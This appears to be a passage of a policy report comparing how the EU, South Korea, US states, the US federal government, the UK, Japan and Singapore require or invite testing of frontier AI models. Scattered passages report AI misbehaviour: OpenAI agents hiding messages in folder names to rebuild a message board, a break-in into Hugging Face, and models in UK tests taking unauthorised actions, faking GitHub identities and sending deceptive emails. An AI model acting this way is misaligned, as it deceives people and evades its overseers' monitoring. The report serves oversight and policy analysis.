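This is a plausible reading, but it would be difficult to enforce against a company that kept its newest model in-house in California. The exemption and its limits come from a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but cannot create a duty by itself. The developer could reply that it had not placed anything on the EU market. The leading companies have stronger models in-house than on sale, and the EU may have the least control over these stronger models, even though they give it the most reason to worry.

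### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. For the year before that, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed risk assessments with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as still the preferred first step, with the formal powers available when dialogue is not enough.

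The first formal requests for information went out later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers before the EU and 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn announcement of the requests, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

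The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to MLex. Virkkunen later said that about ten of them, the ones with the most advanced models, received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

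The safety questions covered independent external evaluations, security against physical, human and AI-related threats, and how companies monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent the companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation, because assessing these models takes great expertise and enough time. The focus on external evaluation may prove the most important part of the exercise. Article 55 does not require outside evaluators, but a company without them now has to explain that to its regulator, whether or not it signed the Code.

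Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules for AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request, but this should not reassure the recipients, because Article 101 allows fines for model developers that fail to comply with a request under Article 91.

Regnier said that developers had already handed over information in response to the requests, but he would not describe it. In his analysis of 2 December, Mätzler treated these first requests as the signal that active enforcement had begun, although a request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

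Estimates of the AI Office's staff vary. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen, in a parliamentary answer before the powers took effect, gave a total of more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. The New Indian Express later put the total at around 125. Fewer still could evaluate a frontier model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the responsible unit, fewer than four for each company that received the safety questions.

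A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, which has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, which may be the best way to learn about tests that a company left out of its report.

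Some observers doubt this will be enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Benifei, who thinks the Act correctly anticipated rogue agents, also considers the office badly understaffed.

Access has also been a problem, and the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission plans to have a secure platform for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models by the end of 2026, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. The platform will not help if developers or their governments withhold the models. An unnamed EU official conceded that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe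 depends on their technology.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Outside the EU, binding duties to test are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and of the 20 jurisdictions, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Many governments had set up bodies to evaluate AI, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on their findings.

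South Korea's law is binding but requires less than the European one. Article 32 of the AI Basic Act applies to AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold, which the government has set by decree at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. It therefore does not apply to the fifteen or so models that CSIS counted between the two thresholds. Article 32 covers a system above the threshold only if it also meets the decree's conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

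The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. It must also run a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of all this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The Act probably requires some testing in practice, because it would be hard to assess a frontier model's risks without it. But Article 32 does not mention adversarial testing, elicitation or outside evaluators. It leaves the methods to the ministry, which publishes them in a notice. Officials can change the notice without a vote in parliament, so they can update it quickly as tests improve, but they can also weaken it quickly.

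The Act has a separate category for "high-impact" AI, which covers systems based on their use in fields such as healthcare and energy, rather than on how much compute went into them. Companies that offer these systems must make an effort to have them verified or certified in advance, but this provision does not require the systems to pass a test.

The ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order it to correct or stop a violation. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer that fails to assess a model's risks can be fined only if it then disobeys the ministry's order to correct the failure. When the Act took effect, the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year.

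| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions |
| Main duty | Evaluate the model, test it adversarially and mitigate systemic risks | Identify, assess and mitigate risks |
| Outside evaluators | Expected of Code signatories, with two exceptions | Not mentioned in Article 32 |
| What officials can do | Demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it | Demand information, inspect premises, order a correction or a stop |
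| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won |
| Fines possible from | 2 August 2026 | Late January 2027 at the earliest |

For a large foreign developer, the maximum Korean fine of $20,000 is less than the cost of a serious evaluation. Ruling out a 1% success rate on Zero Energy, for example, would cost roughly $50,000. An order to stop would be a more serious threat, since the company could lose its Korean customers.

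## Laws that oblige developers to publish their methods and be audited: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, follow it and report the results, but do not specify which tests to run. A company that skips a test it promised to run can therefore break the law, whereas without such a law it would mainly risk embarrassment.

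### What California requires in a safety framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Act covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the 10^26 threshold. Like New York's law, it counts later training towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

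A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
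- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item does not seem to cover attacks in which a skilled hacking team uses a model to work faster but directs each step itself, however much damage the attacks do. The EU's Code of Practice covers cyber offence without this restriction, and it also covers harmful manipulation.

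On testing, the framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must also describe how the developer chooses safeguards based on the results, how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it approaches "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards. SB 53 sets no minimum for elicitation, computing time or number of runs. The EU's Article 55 ties evaluations to the state of the art, whereas SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they take standards and best practices into account.

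A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could lawfully report that they were not involved at all. A system card can serve as this report, so companies that already published detailed cards may have had little to change. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions.

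Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose model was about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold without anyone's permission, as long as it published its reasons.

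### Internal models, incidents and fines

SB 53 covers internal deployment more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. The framework must address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check them against what the company says in public.

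All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The narrow definition of an incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

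It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. The known harm was access to servers and private code, not deaths or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board by hiding messages in folder names, which might count as deception, but the state would have to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, but a less forthcoming company might conclude that it did not have to report it.

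A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement or does not follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the Act's fines do not apply to them.

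SB 53 does not give officials the power to test a model, inspect a laboratory or stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The Act bars developers from punishing safety staff for telling the Attorney General about a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who noticed a problem while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

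### New York's shorter deadline and Illinois' audits

New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a fifth of California's usual deadline. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But CSIS notes that the act lacks the whistleblower protections in most comparable laws, which could make it harder for the state to learn that a company has broken its promises.

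Legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed law. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

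Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, SB 315, which also makes developers publish a safety framework. From 2028, the largest developers must undergo an independent audit every year. An auditor who could see a developer's records might discover that it ran a test three times and reported only the best result, which nobody could learn from the system card alone. But because the audits are annual, one may take place months after a model is launched.

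The table compares these laws with two that California passed in 2026 to regulate auditors.

| Law | Who has duties | Main requirement | Outside checks on developers | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Must disclose whether it used them | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Must disclose whether it used them | In force from 1 January 2027 |
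| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Annual independent audit of the largest developers | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency and the auditors it designates | Set criteria for expert auditors | None required | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Register and meet independence rules | None required | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

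### California's rules for auditors

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in February 2026 that audit requirements could return under California's next governor. On 9 September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire them.

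SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028, the agency must develop criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them, for instance over a conflict of interest. A developer may pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

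The Act expressly makes using such an organisation voluntary for developers. But if someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the Act is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore choose to be audited.

AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of compliance with SB 53 would seem to qualify, while a red-teaming exercise before a launch probably would not. From 2029, nobody may offer or carry out such an audit without registering with the state. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from:

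- working for a company if they have a financial, business or other interest likely to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee alone doesn't count;
- auditing their own work, such as a control they designed for the company;
- assigning someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit.

These rules could affect arrangements like Accenture's with Anthropic, because the two companies run a joint business group. The rules are weaker on auditors who hope to work for the company they audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining that company, but the final text only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

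The audit report must say whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, if those are within the audit's scope. It must also describe any material gaps in the auditor's access to information and systems, which would help readers judge how much to trust a three-day review. The company is the only party to which the auditor must give the report, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

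### How much the frameworks promise

All of these laws depend on what developers put in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

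Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds contained words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no method for measuring them. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because they concentrated on established categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. For loss of control, companies typically described open research directions rather than safeguards they would apply.

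Most frameworks also allowed companies to avoid costly decisions. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a developer could test more or less carefully than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. They add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study came out before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether legal force has made frameworks better or worse.

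A law that holds developers to their own promises may reward vague ones. Suppose one developer promises outside testers 20 working days with every new model, while another promises to consult outsiders "as appropriate". If both give testers three days, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The second is much harder to fine, although its testing was no better. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

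Audits alone would not fix this, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed a weak framework and still know little about whether the model is safe. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standards. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said his colleagues were also considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

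Supporters of the state laws reply that publication is a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Publication also allows comparison. Stelling and colleagues could score the 12 frameworks only because the companies had published them. They found that a company adopting the best practice already in use for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A legislator who wanted stricter rules could start with those practices, which the industry would struggle to call impossible. For risk analysis, the part of the framework closest to testing, the combined best practices would score only 39%, so copying competitors would help least there.

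Evidence is mixed on whether publication leads to better frameworks. Illinois went further than California by requiring audits, and California followed SB 53 with rules for auditors within a year of passing it. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. SB 53 now requires developers to publish a justification for any material change, which makes weakened commitments easier to notice but does not prevent them.

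In their November 2026 report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a critical first step that others should follow. They argue that it helps with the dilemma between acting too early, which can lock in bad rules, and waiting for evidence, which can leave the public exposed. They note that some hypothetical risks were documented in the year after the law passed, as models exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. They recommend that California build its evaluation capacity, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

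The report is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53, so it does not prove that the law has made models safer. It treats some basic choices as still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. One contributor, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives those reports, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

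### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national standard, arguing that different rules in each state would slow American companies down. Only Congress can clearly settle the matter, and it has been reluctant to do so. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

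President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. States whose laws counted as "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify such laws, but that work had stalled by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

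In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considered too burdensome. It proposed letting states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, but wrote that they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). That would rule out laws like SB 53, which set rules for how developers document and manage the risks of building a model.

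The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also voted in July to seek comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that the executive order, the White House proposal and the FTC statement are not statutes.

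Federal pressure can affect state laws even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version, which relies on giving people notice, removed many safety and testing requirements. The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change, but other states may see a risk in passing laws they would have to defend against the federal government.

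The main attempt in Congress to limit such state laws is now the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. One of its sponsors, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes and that she may proceed without him. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for her version.

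Under such a rule, someone would have to decide which state laws are weaker. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline than California's but lacks California's whistleblower protections, so the answer could depend on whether a court compared whole laws or single provisions. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also allows the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

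Two of the three speakers at the December panel doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how far it would go. Meanwhile, developers have to comply with the state laws.

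## Governments that test by invitation: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore

No law in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan or Singapore obliges every developer of a frontier model to let the government test it before release. Officials ask for access instead, and most of the leading American developers have agreed. The developer signs an agreement on access and confidentiality, then hands over an early version of the model, often with some safeguards removed. Government evaluators, some with security clearances, test the model and report their findings to the developer. The developer then decides what to fix and when to launch, because the evaluators cannot block a release.

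### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

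Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. This is an advantage over most private evaluators, since a realistic test of weapons knowledge may need secret questions and answers. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI can also retest a model after its release.

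*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI patched vulnerabilities uncovered through their work with CAISI, which is the clearest benefit so far. Developers have good reason to fix flaws that would embarrass them after launch, so a voluntary scheme works well for such findings. It offers less protection if evaluators conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, because acting on that conclusion could cost the developer a lot of money.

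### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

The order of June 2026 created a second route for testing, run mainly by security agencies. Its text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process:

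1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
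4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not reach the threshold by being able to help someone make a biological weapon or by tending to escape its developer's control. CAISI could still test for those risks under its own agreements. The order requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but does not put the department in charge. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful role, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

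The order's 30 days are counted back from the date a developer gives a model to trusted partners. Many news reports get this wrong. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, for example, describes them as the 30 days before a company releases its model. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. Under the order's wording, the government could start testing on 30 January. On the common reading, it could not start until 2 March, when the partners would already have the model.

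Thirty days is also the maximum. A draft that the president declined to sign in May had set it at 90. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that allowed two days would still comply. Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as adequate for most evaluations. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see its own results.

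Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can set up under section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict two of Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order.

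### A framework that only its participants have seen

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August 2026 and went through it with companies on 4 August, but has kept the text private. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies taking part. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

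Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies carry out the review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

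The same account states that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would make the framework one of the few rules anywhere to restrict internal deployment. But "employees" could also mean government staff, since the order calls for protections against insider risk when the government holds a model. Until the text is published, it would be unwise to count this as a limit on internal use.

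Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing that late avoids the problem UK AISI had with Claude Mythos Preview, when a later checkpoint did better than the one it had first tested. But a developer a few weeks from launch has little time to retrain a model if the test goes badly.

The framework excludes open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most because nobody can recall them afterwards. Nolan points out that this leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, although their developers might well have declined an American invitation anyway. The exclusion may spare developers of open models some work, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

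Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because developers could train their models to do well on a published test and attackers might learn from the tasks. These reasons don't apply to the rules on who can take part, how long a review lasts or what happens to the results. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about joining a scheme whose terms they had not seen. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

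Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the framework is working. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish results, or even disclose that a review took place. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive", but the public cannot check what the reviewers found.

Critics with different views of regulation object to this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only technology companies know what they are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

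### The case for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists accepts the order's aims but objects that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. If the agency set the threshold too high or used a weak scaffold, a dangerous model could go unreviewed without anyone outside government knowing.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. It takes this division of work from FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use. It considers the extra cost manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. These resources make the proposal practical, but the contracts would limit the centres' independence because the NSA is part of that department.

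The federation's second proposal is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. No public criteria exist, though the status could give a bank or a power company a head start in finding its own weaknesses. This proposal would be easier to carry out than the first because officials could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

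### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Unlike the June order, which deals with what a model can do in a cyberattack, the accord deals with how a company supervises its own models.

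The companies set dates for this work at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and the companies are to announce how they will introduce controls to keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

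| Arrangement | Developers known to take part | Who examines the model or company | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Capabilities that matter for national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Officials from several agencies | Mainly cyber capabilities, against a classified benchmark |
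| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | An external auditor hired by the company | Model safety and internal controls |

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that the accord closely resembles the pledges President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023. The one advance he identifies is that companies agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told him that the Biden administration had recognised even then that voluntary promises would not be enough.

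The accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it when it named its four outside assessors in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But each company hires its own auditor, and the announced milestones do not include publishing the auditor's findings. The companies promised the president they would meet the milestone dates, but missing one would not be illegal.

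Other legal action doesn't depend on a company's consent. ITPro also reported that California sued OpenAI the same week as that announcement. The state's Attorney General described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### The United Kingdom: a strong institute without legal powers

Sanger calls CAISI a "bit player" in current debates and describes UK AISI as far larger and more powerful. UK AISI's power comes from its staff, computing budget and reputation with developers. Schwab and colleagues found that it has no statutory mandate, tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot compel a company to change a model in response to test results.

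Within those limits, the institute does more than many laws require, including studies of human uplift. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions and found only two documents that provide for uplift testing: the EU's Code of Practice and the British institute's description of its methods.

It also publishes many of its results, including some that are awkward for developers, such as Astra's supply-chain attacks. It has also disclosed the failures in its own July tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions the institute counted. The models created fake GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and manipulated real software maintainers. No comparable public record exists for reviews under the American framework, so outside researchers can learn much more from the British arrangement, even though both are voluntary.

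Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Schwab and colleagues, whose data collection ended in July 2026, found no binding duty to test in the UK and no draft bill that would create one, though they found such bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Developers therefore still give the institute access voluntarily and could withdraw it without breaking any law.

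### Japan and Singapore

Japan's safety institute has no enforcement powers, but the government can require tests as a customer. Its 2026 guideline on buying generative AI uses check sheets that require suppliers to test their systems. Officials verify a system before it is used and again after a major update to the model. These requirements bind only companies that sell to the government.

Official guidance in Japan can carry more weight than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers on national security grounds, which named no company, although everyone understood which one it was aimed at. Such pressure probably works best on firms that need a ministry's goodwill and may work less well on an American developer with few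 staff in Japan.

Singapore has focused on helping companies test their own systems. Its AI Verify framework and a 2026 starter kit for applications built on language models belong to a set of guidance covering red-teaming, safety testing and resistance to prompt injection. AI Verify also names specific technical attacks, which few government toolkits do. This helps small companies without their own red teams, but all of the guidance is voluntary. The only firm commitment Schwab and colleagues found was the government's pledge, in its 2023 national strategy, to test frontier models itself. Singapore has also proposed a baseline set of safety tests and, eventually, a scheme to accredit testers.

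### How rare binding tests are

Voluntary arrangements are much more common than legal duties. Schwab and colleagues identified 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Six were in binding law, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model. One was the EU's Article 55. The other was South Korea's provision on certifying high-impact systems, which requires companies only to make an effort.

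Even the non-binding provisions mostly leave organisations to do their own testing. Ninety of the 136 involved self-assessment and 30 allowed for an independent third party, while some offered a choice. Most named a kind of test but did not state a benchmark or what would count as failure. Another 23 set up bodies or programmes for evaluation but did not require anyone to be evaluated.

The survey leaves out the United States and China, and it excludes defence and national security rules in every country. It could therefore miss a secret arrangement like the American one in another country, though this would not change its conclusion about public law.

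### What voluntary testing gains, and what happens when a developer holds back

Voluntary schemes can start quickly. The White House produced its framework in two months, and UK AISI published its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the EU waited months for access to Mythos. The EU could not enforce its rules on these models until August, so its delay reflects the wait for a law to take effect more than any weakness in the legal powers themselves.

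Developers may also share more when they don't expect a penalty. They have given CAISI and UK AISI versions of their models without safeguards, which the AI Office might need several formal steps to obtain. But this trust depends on officials not using tests to penalize developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reports that, before the August framework, OpenAI and Anthropic had both complained of inconsistent reviews. After the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, a developer could reasonably worry that officials who were shown a weakness would issue an order instead of letting the developer fix it.

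Industry also wants speed more than anything else from a review. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, said a review should take "a few days or a few weeks". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that oversight before release could slow innovation to Washington's pace. Apollo Research's three days with Astra suggest that a few days would be too short for serious work.

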